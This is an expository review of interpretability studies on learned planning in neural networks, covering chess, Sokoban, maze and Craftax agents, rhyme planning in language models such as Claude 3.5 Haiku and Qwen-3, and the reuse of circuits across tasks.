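Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It picks a move in a single pass, without the loop that the Sokoban agent has.

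The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. Each has one best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that mattered a lot to the strong network and little to the weak one. They then copied activity from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle averaged only 0.55.

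One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Deleting that single connection, one number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention patterns, reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook and seem to help work out the consequences of the third move. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

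Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles, each with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares them. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, but concedes that he can't tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

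His results are also evidence about sharing, but only within chess. L12H12 does a similar job for the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network reuses one mechanism to look different distances ahead. However, that head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines without a checkmate. So even within chess, the look-ahead is partly general and partly specialised for certain kinds of position.

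A network can contain a planner and still not follow its plans. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters. The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, and most of their solutions involved a sacrifice.

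The later layers favored safe play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Leela's usual training procedure would have put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move in these positions, so the training objective was not the cause. Even if someone changed the target of the look-ahead, existing preferences in the later layers might therefore still override the result.

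### Why a fixed goal can't test retargeting

The Sokoban agent was rewarded for getting boxes onto targets, and Leela's network learned to choose winning moves. Nothing in their training pushed either one to learn how to pursue a different goal. The interventions in Sokoban changed the route but not the goal, since the box still ended up on a target. This would be like marking a road as closed on the navigation program's internal map, so that the driver takes another road to the same destination.

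To make the Sokoban agent push boxes into corners, an experimenter would have to find where the agent stores its goal and write "corners" there in a form the rest of the network could use. If the agent then wandered aimlessly, the experimenter would learn very little. The agent might have no such place, or it might have one but lack a suitable representation of the new goal, because corners had only ever been somewhere to avoid.

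An easier experiment would be to write a false target into the channels that mark targets. The extension kernels would probably build a path to it. But this would change the agent's information about the world, not the kind of thing it pursues, because it would still be pushing boxes onto what its internal map marks as targets. A better test needs an agent that already pursues more than one kind of thing.

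### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that another group had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The agent is a network with 3.5 million weights and no recurrent loop. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

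The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using only three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict its choice 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. An efficient maze-solver wouldn't need this distance, because it has to walk around the walls, so the agent seems to go after the cheese partly because it looks close.

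About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found 11 whose activity peaks where the cheese is. They replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from another maze and recorded whether the agent's preferred move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

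They then edited the location directly by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. In channel 55, one of the 11 channels, they set the number at a position of their choosing to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they calculated the probability that the agent would take each correct step on the shortest path to the chosen square, and averaged these as

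$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. The average over all squares in 13×13 mazes was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. If every step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk it without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts. In practice some squares were easy to steer towards and others very hard.

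The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top right corner. The edit raised its chances of reaching such squares, but those chances were low to begin with. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's behavior by adding vectors to the network's activity or subtracting them, but each vector worked in only one direction. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did nothing. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If each vector simply turned the strength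 of a goal up or down, both adding and subtracting should have worked.

Mini and colleagues describe the agent's goals as retargetable, and they are in the sense that changing the stored location sends the agent somewhere new without retraining. But the edit may only make the agent act as if the cheese were in a new place. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits that reading. Editing channel 55 could not make the agent look for a key or avoid dead ends.

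The edit also doesn't show how the agent gets to the new location. The agent might plan a path there, or it might follow its old habit of heading for the top right and turn aside when the false cheese is close enough. The second explanation would explain why the edit controls the agent poorly far from its usual path.

### Changing goals in a richer game

*Searching for Goals* directly tries Wentworth's retargeting proposal on a small agent. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which it gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to stay alive. It earns rewards for a series of increasingly difficult achievements. The researchers hoped such a game would encourage long-range reasoning that an agent could aim at many different goals. They used a transformer with about 5 million weights that can refer back to its recent observations, and trained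 it for a billion steps.

A forum post about the same problem, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, suggests that researchers may be able to find where an agent represents its goal without understanding its whole search. The Craftax researchers took this kind of approach, training probes to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing and hoping to use what the probes learned to give it a different goal.

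The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

The probe result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because when the observation reveals the goal, a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the agent also stores the goal. The comparison worked in Sokoban because a simple probe can't calculate a route from the board. A better test in Craftax would use moments when the agent sees the same thing but is partway through different projects. The failed steering is more informative, although it rules out only the vectors the researchers tried.

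Their second approach changed the agent's weights. It had four steps:

1. Copy the trained agent and give the copy another 50 million steps of training with a different reward, such as one for killing cows only. Penalise large changes to its weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Transplant the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave the rest alone.
4. Play 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward the original agent now earns.

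Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. The researchers show episodes in which transplants made the agent hunt cows, craft torches or build bridges across water.

A forum version of the study, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, describes these as weights that "determine which rewards the agent maximises". In its discussion, *Searching for Goals* more cautiously calls the results inconclusive. Overall, it interprets the agent as having goal-linked reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. It also suggests that each goal has its own set of weights, with no shared set that could be given any goal.

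### A new target or a stronger habit?

A transplant that makes an agent kill more cows could have given a planner a new target, so that the agent now chooses its actions by whether they lead to dead cows. Or it could have strengthened a habit, such as hitting any cow within reach.

A hypothetical agent has only habits and always takes the action with the highest score. It is standing between a cow and some coal. Its cow habit gives hitting the cow a score of 1, and its coal habit gives mining the coal a score of 3, so it mines. If a transplant makes the cow habit four times as strong, hitting the cow scores 4 and the agent does that instead. When no cow is in view, the cow habit contributes nothing and the agent behaves as it did before. Over 1,000 episodes it will still kill many more cows, and the experimenter will see a large increase in the new reward.

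An agent that planned would change its behaviour before it saw a cow. It might leave a cave to look for grassland, or collect stone for a bridge because the cows are on the other side of a river. The two possibilities make different predictions:

| Situation | A planner with a new target | An agent with a stronger habit |
|---|---|---|
| No cow in view | Goes to look for one | Carries on as before |
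| Cows on the far side of a river | Collects stone and builds a bridge | Kills only the cows it happens to reach |
| A goal that the agent has never practised | Can pursue it after a change to the stored target | Needs more training |

The first row is not decisive, because 50 million steps of training could also teach the agent a habit of walking to grassland. The second row is better evidence if the agent did not meet the obstacle while learning to hunt cows. An average reward over ordinary episodes can't separate the two explanations, because it mixes these situations.

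The small number of changed weights isn't strong evidence for a goal slot. Five hundred weights are probably too few to hold a complex new skill, and the original agent already knew how to find and kill cows. But strengthening an existing habit may also take very few weights. The penalty on large changes favoured small edits, whether they changed a goal or strengthened a habit.

The source of the transplanted weights is a bigger problem for the claim that the agent is retargetable. They came from a copy that had trained on the new goal for 50 million steps, so they may contain skill as well as a goal. A retargetable planner would not need that training. The maze experiment was a cleaner test in this respect, because the researchers wrote in the new location by hand and the network had never trained for it. However, it could change only a location.

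The third row of the table matters most for Wentworth's proposal, because developers would want to insert a goal that the network was not trained on. *Searching for Goals* acknowledges that it is unclear how transplants could do this, since each one requires training on the new goal first.

### From small agents to large models

The Sokoban agent shows that ordinary training can produce a planner that nobody designed, which matters for the theoretical dispute. But the agent had two advantages. First, Sokoban levels may have few regularities to exploit, and Vendrov had already made an exception for domains like that. Second, DRC is recurrent and applies the same filters to every square at every tick, so unlike a standard transformer it can learn a search step once and reuse it everywhere. Recurrence may not be essential, however. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban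 agent without it, and Leela's network looks ahead without it too.

Each of these agents plays a single game, so none of them can show whether unrelated domains share a planner. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but that agent is a separate network. Evidence about whether planning is shared has to come from networks that learn many tasks at once.

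The failure to find a retargetable planner in the Craftax agent is only weak evidence about whether large language models have one. The agent had 5 million weights and the same reward scheme throughout its original training, so it was under much less pressure than a language model to keep its methods separate from any one goal. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents based on language models may have learned about nearly any goal that developers would want to give them, but a model could know about a goal without having a planner that can be directed at it.

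The methods may not carry over easily to language models either. In the Sokoban and maze agents, the internal grids line up with the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a square. A language model that reads a description of a maze has no such grid built in. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grid mazes. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal, saved the model's activity, and patched it into a run on the original maze, one layer at a time. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's chosen action.

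They also ran 144 controls in which the action should have stayed the same, and it always did. But a patch with no effect would pass those controls too. The model may still have an internal target. It could store the goal's position in several layers, or later layers could read the original position from the prompt again after the patch. Changing several layers together would better test both possibilities.

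## Planning circuits traced inside language models

In ordinary text, researchers can't tell in advance which later word a model might be planning or where it would store the plan. Rhyming couplets make this easier. The word to plan is the last word of the second line, which has to rhyme with the last word of the first. The line break is a good point to choose it, because a model that waited until the end of the second line could find that no rhyming word fit what it had already written.

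### Rabbits and habits

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph linked "rabbit" to activity at the line break, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, in which features for the rhyme and the meaning combine at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

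When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. Activating a feature they had found in another poem made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that usually precede comparisons. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model chose different wording leading up to "habit".

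The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems to see how often this works. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

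This comes closer to retargeting than swapping Texas for California did, because the model had to write a different line to reach the new word. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, so the researchers had used an ordinary concept as a target, not one reserved for planning. But the target was always a word at the end of a line of verse, and the 70% figure counts only how the lines ended. Some lines needed hardly any preparation, such as one about bookshelves that ended "vibrant and green".

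Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have failed to capture some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

### Forward and backward planning

The two halves of this result match Hanna and Ameisen's two requirements for planning. In the formal version of these requirements, a model has read $n$ tokens and internally represents some word or concept $t$.

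- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so $t$ is not simply the next token.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write words before $t$ that make $t$ fit.

A model does latent planning when it plans both forward and backward without writing the plan down. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write the next word, "is", whatever the capital was.

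### An accountant and one dog

Hanna and Ameisen began with plans that look only a word or two ahead. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, from 0.6 billion weights (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B). In one task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model needs to anticipate the word "accountant". In another task, some animals leave and the model has to write how many remain. If one dog is left, it should write "is" rather than "are" before "1".

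All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but only the 14B model did the same with "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an", and the two smallest never did. The smaller models could still do the sums in the other task, but they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The attribution graphs of the 14B model contained features for "accountant", which activated features for saying "an". The researchers tested such planning features by setting them to zero in sentences the model had completed correctly and multiplying them by five in sentences it had got wrong. Where the right article was "an", zeroing the features made it less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely. Where the right article was "a", neither change had much effect, probably because the model writes "a" by default. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features did not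 help.

The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models failed to write "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. They seem to have had the connection from the planned word to the article, but often activated the planned word too weakly to use it.

These results have two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, with no further steps. The researchers tested this by repeating the interventions while holding the other features fixed. The effects became much smaller, which suggests that they depend largely on those other features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the same kind of circuit appears.

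The results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between *el* and *la*. The models had few planning features on those sentences, and changing those features had little effect. The results were better in Chinese, which uses a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "four *head* of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the planned noun's features in one with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% to 52% of swaps, and the rate was generally higher in larger models.

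### Rhyming without much preparation

The same models showed much less planning in couplets. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model wrote a second line with a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuit was different from Haiku's:

1. At the end of the first line, features for its rhyming sound become active, along with features that mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
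3. When the line is nearly over, other features detect this and make attention heads look back at the end of the first line.
4. The heads copy the rhyming sound forward, and this raises the scores of words that rhyme.

The models use the rhyme only near the end of the line. When the researchers boosted the features from the third step too early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

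Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of that line changed too, so Hanna and Ameisen next tested whether those words led up to the new rhyme.

The researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the new one, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the new wording apparently led up to it no better than the original wording did.

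In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model did have features for a particular word that became active shortly before it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". To see what such features do elsewhere, the researchers boosted them while the models continued simple children's stories. Some of the results were convincing. One model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night", and another gave a boy "a recurring dream". But the researchers counted an output as a success only if it contained the word, made sense up to that point and led up to the word in a way that the continuation without boosting had not. Even the 14B model succeeded in at most 10% of cases.

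### What is stored at the line break, and what is used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models that store a rhyme at the line break also use it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families, the largest with 70 billion weights.

Probes were first trained to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, probes on the largest model of each family did much better, and they were more accurate at the line break than at the tokens that followed. This advantage grew with model size in all three families.

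Activation patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui ran a model on a first line ending in "fear" and copied its activity at the line break into a run on a line ending in "fright". They tested five such pairs of prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then took the copied rhyme. With so few pairs, this estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models, patching the line break had almost no effect. Even when Ma and Rui copied every layer at once, no more than 7% of the lines took the new rhyme.

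Most of these models did change their rhyme when the researchers patched the last word of the first line. They seem to attend to that word while generating the second line. Rhyme information may accumulate at the line break because the models attend to the nearby rhyme word from there, even if no later step uses that information.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and mostly stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from one token to the other, ranking heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, and changing the top three together had almost none. When the top five were changed together, 46% of lines took the new rhyme.

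A stricter test isolated the route through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word's activity and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a run on the original prompt, changing nothing else. This gave the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this circuit, the kind of joint effect that Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan warned about.

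The experiment tested only forward planning, because Ma and Rui counted the rhymes and did not measure whether the earlier words led up to them. It also doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B had stored a particular word by the line break, since the model might have stored only a sound.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded that implicit planning is universal and already present in models with one billion weights. They steered 23 models of up to 32 billion weights from one rhyming sound to another. For each pair of sounds, they averaged the activity at one token over 85 first lines of each kind, and added a multiple of the difference,

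$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}),$$

to the same token in a new prompt. At the last word of the first line, this worked in all the models, though less well in those that rhymed badly to begin with. At the line break, it had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, an older model that Ma and Rui had not tested.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether a line's wording would lead to its rhyme without the first line. When the first line ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete the rest. If it completed "bathed in a golden" with "light" again, the wording must have helped, because nothing else could have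 suggested the rhyme. In every model, unsteered lines led back to their rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines generally did so about as often as unsteered ones.

The same method worked on questions that each suggested one of two nouns needing different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question made the answer more likely to contain the other noun and the article that matches it. But when the question more strongly suggested the original noun, the models wrote the new one much less often than they would have if the question had suggested it.

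Steering might change only the verb, which might then change the answer. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B with a question in which seven keys become three. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering had changed the planned number as well as the verb. But this prompt was unusually favourable. Across the whole test set, steering changed the number in less than a tenth of cases.

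Steering towards a particular word in a couplet was also harder than steering towards a sound. In one test with "night" and "light", steering changed the chance of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may need a larger model.

### Planning and improvising in the same program

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition of planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They looked for features that promote a token the model will write later. They counted such a feature as planning only if subtracting it changed the next token, removed the later token from the output, and changed at least one token between them.

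They applied this definition to Gemma-2-2B, starting with the couplet about the carrot. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which ends on one of Haiku's two rhymes, but no feature met the definition. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word, so it had improvised the rhyme.

The model planned in some short programs. One task was to compute a tetrahedral number, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Just before the model wrote the formula's first bracket, features for the "2" in $n+2$ were already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model wrote a different kind of program, which failed. Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They left the rest unclassified, including cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where steering turned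 the output into nonsense. The model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

Without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right answer. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose among plans it could already form.

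The test is less demanding than its three requirements suggest, because the last can follow from the first. In a sorting task, suppressing a feature made the model close a bracket early, so nothing that belonged inside the bracket could appear after that. Nainani and colleagues also acknowledge that some features that passed the test promoted many unrelated words. The count of 13 could therefore be too high, though it could also be too low, because the method can find only plans that its features represent.

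### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Finding on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the line break | Forward and backward planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for rhyming sounds, at the end of the first line | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
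| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | All activity at one token | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between two rhyming sounds, at one token | Forward and backward planning in every model |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features that promote a later token | Improvisation |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Gemma-2-2B is very small. Training or design must matter as well as size, because Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights used the line break and the larger Llama-3, with 70 billion, did not.

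Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, while Maar and colleagues found it everywhere. Both tested Qwen-3 at 8B and 14B, so different models can't explain the disagreement, but they tested the words leading up to the rhyme differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme, so the model had other ways to find the rhyme and a helpful lead-up could make little difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so the lead-up was the only help available. A single well-chosen word just before the rhyme, such as "golden" before "light", can also count as backward planning in their test. Both results would make sense if these models prepare for a rhyme mainly in the last few words before it, which would also fit the features Hanna and Ameisen found for short phrases like "in the night".

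Where the intervention is made also matters. If someone changes the activity at the last word of the first line, the model may later look back at that position and find a different word to rhyme with, even if it had planned nothing in advance. A successful change at the line break is better evidence that the model prepared something in advance, but most of the models failed that test.

The word "universal" causes some of the remaining confusion. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in every model after averaging over many prompts. Nainani and colleagues say planning is not universal, by which they mean that one model plans on some prompts and not on others. Both can be true, and the half of Haiku's poems without planned-word features would fit either view.

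### Planning learned one task at a time

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 does not have one planning circuit for everything. They think each model acquires planning abilities piecemeal, starting with common tasks that matter most to its training score. A small model may learn to choose "an" in anticipation of "accountant" but have no capacity left to learn to plan couplets.

The successful circuits share a motif in which features for the planned word activate other features that help choose the words before it. The planned-word features seem to be general, since the "accountant" features represent accountants and are active in other texts about them. The features they activate differ with the task, because choosing an article and choosing a verb require different features.

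One experiment separates these two parts fairly well. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted planning features from the "a" and "an" task in children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put an article before it. If the models had a planner that prepared for any target, the right article should have appeared much more often. (Strong steering can also force a word out before the model has a chance to prepare for it, so the result isn't decisive.)

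Maar and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-2-9B. Two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line. In four couplets, copying these heads' activity from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. When the model answered questions, the two heads contributed little, and a different head seemed to matter most.

The models' failures are weaker evidence for separate circuits. In Spanish, the Qwen-3 models had few features for the planned noun, so even a shared planner would have had no target. A more direct test would disable the features that prepare for "an" and measure whether the model also gets worse at choosing verbs or rhymes.

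Current evidence suggests that these models use shared concepts to plan for different kinds of task, and that a planned word can be any concept the model has, but that the machinery that acts on the plan is at least partly separate for each kind. This separation would complicate Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. Researchers could write the new target in the model's own concepts, as he hoped, but they might have to insert it separately for each kind of task.

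All the evidence for separate circuits comes from very simple tasks and models with at most 14 billion parameters. A model with more capacity might merge its circuits or just learn more of them. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and that forward planning developed before backward planning. Planning for "an" increased gradually, with the middle-sized models falling between the small ones and the 14B model. The increase was abrupt at the line break in Gemma-3, where patching had no effect at 12B but a large effect at 27B.

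They suggest two reasons why planning appears late. Backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of target needs its own preparation, so training may produce easier improvements first. Standard training also does little to penalize a lack of planning, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training might favor planning more strongly.

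### From a word to a project

The plans in these experiments have a single target, usually fewer than a dozen tokens away. A person planning a large program, by contrast, must set subgoals, order them and revise the plan when something fails. Haiku's choice between "rabbit" and "habit" comes closest to search, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model compared the lines each word would lead to.

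The experiments show that a language model can use a later outcome to shape the steps towards it. That makes longer hidden plans more plausible, but a model may not need them to finish a project. It can write down an outline and consult it, so each step requires only a short plan.

Attempts to find longer hidden plans have given weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In some models, a probe on the activity at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all of that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words leading up to the animal also weren't very specific to it. One sentence introduced a "small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

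In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each, and used another model to divide the stories into events. An event could involve a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based on how often each type occurred overall.

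A reader can also guess where a story is going, so this doesn't by itself show that the models plan several events ahead. Jung and colleagues therefore compared the probes with predictors that had access only to the text so far. The probes did clearly better only for the next event, so the results for later events don't require a hidden plan beyond what the story already suggests.

They also tried to steer the stories using what a probe had learned. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of events that changed relationships rose by 17 percentage points with steering in one direction and fell by 24 with steering in the other. The researchers steered at every token, so this shows that they could influence the kind of story the model wrote, but not that the model had stored a plan at any particular point. In Gemma-4, where the probes were most accurate, strong steering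 in either direction made such events less common and often made the text break down.

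## Subroutines reused across tasks

The circuits that prepare for "an", for a verb and for a rhyme seem to be at least partly separate, but they could still share subroutines, such as one for counting or adding. Researchers have found several such subroutines in language models, and some serve tasks that look unrelated.

### How researchers test for reuse

Researchers usually start with a circuit they found on one task. They then check whether the circuit for another task has the same parts, whether the original circuit can do the other task on its own, and whether an intervention has the same effect on both tasks.

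The simplest measure is overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of connections in two circuits, their overlap is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 connections each that have 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33.

Overlap doesn't show that the common parts do the same job. For that, researchers measure faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

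$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. $G$ is the full model. $C$ is the model with all activity outside the circuit replaced by activity from a prompt with a different answer. $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's activity replaced as well. If $m$ is 5 for $G$, 4 for $C$ and 1 for $\varnothing$, the circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. To test for reuse, researchers take the circuit from one task and calculate its faithfulness on another.

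### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In an early test of reuse, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium has the same circuit that the smaller GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They compared it with the circuit for another task, in which the model reads a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour.

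In both tasks, the model has to copy one item from a short list, and it does so in similar stages:

1. Some attention heads detect a repeated word, such as "John" or "pencil".
2. Other heads use the repetition to guide the choice. For names, inhibition heads turn later heads away from the repeated name. For colours, content gatherer heads point them towards the right colour.
3. Mover heads copy the word they attend to into the answer.

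Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. The other seven were three inhibition heads, three content gatherers and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit other researchers had found for comparing the size of numbers shares essentially no heads with the names circuit in GPT-2 small.

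GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know the wrong colours in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have used the heads to find the answer itself. Forcing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence of reuse. These heads work mainly through the mover heads, which paid less attention to the wrong colours after the change. The same connection can therefore suppress a repeated name in one task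 and a wrong colour in the other.

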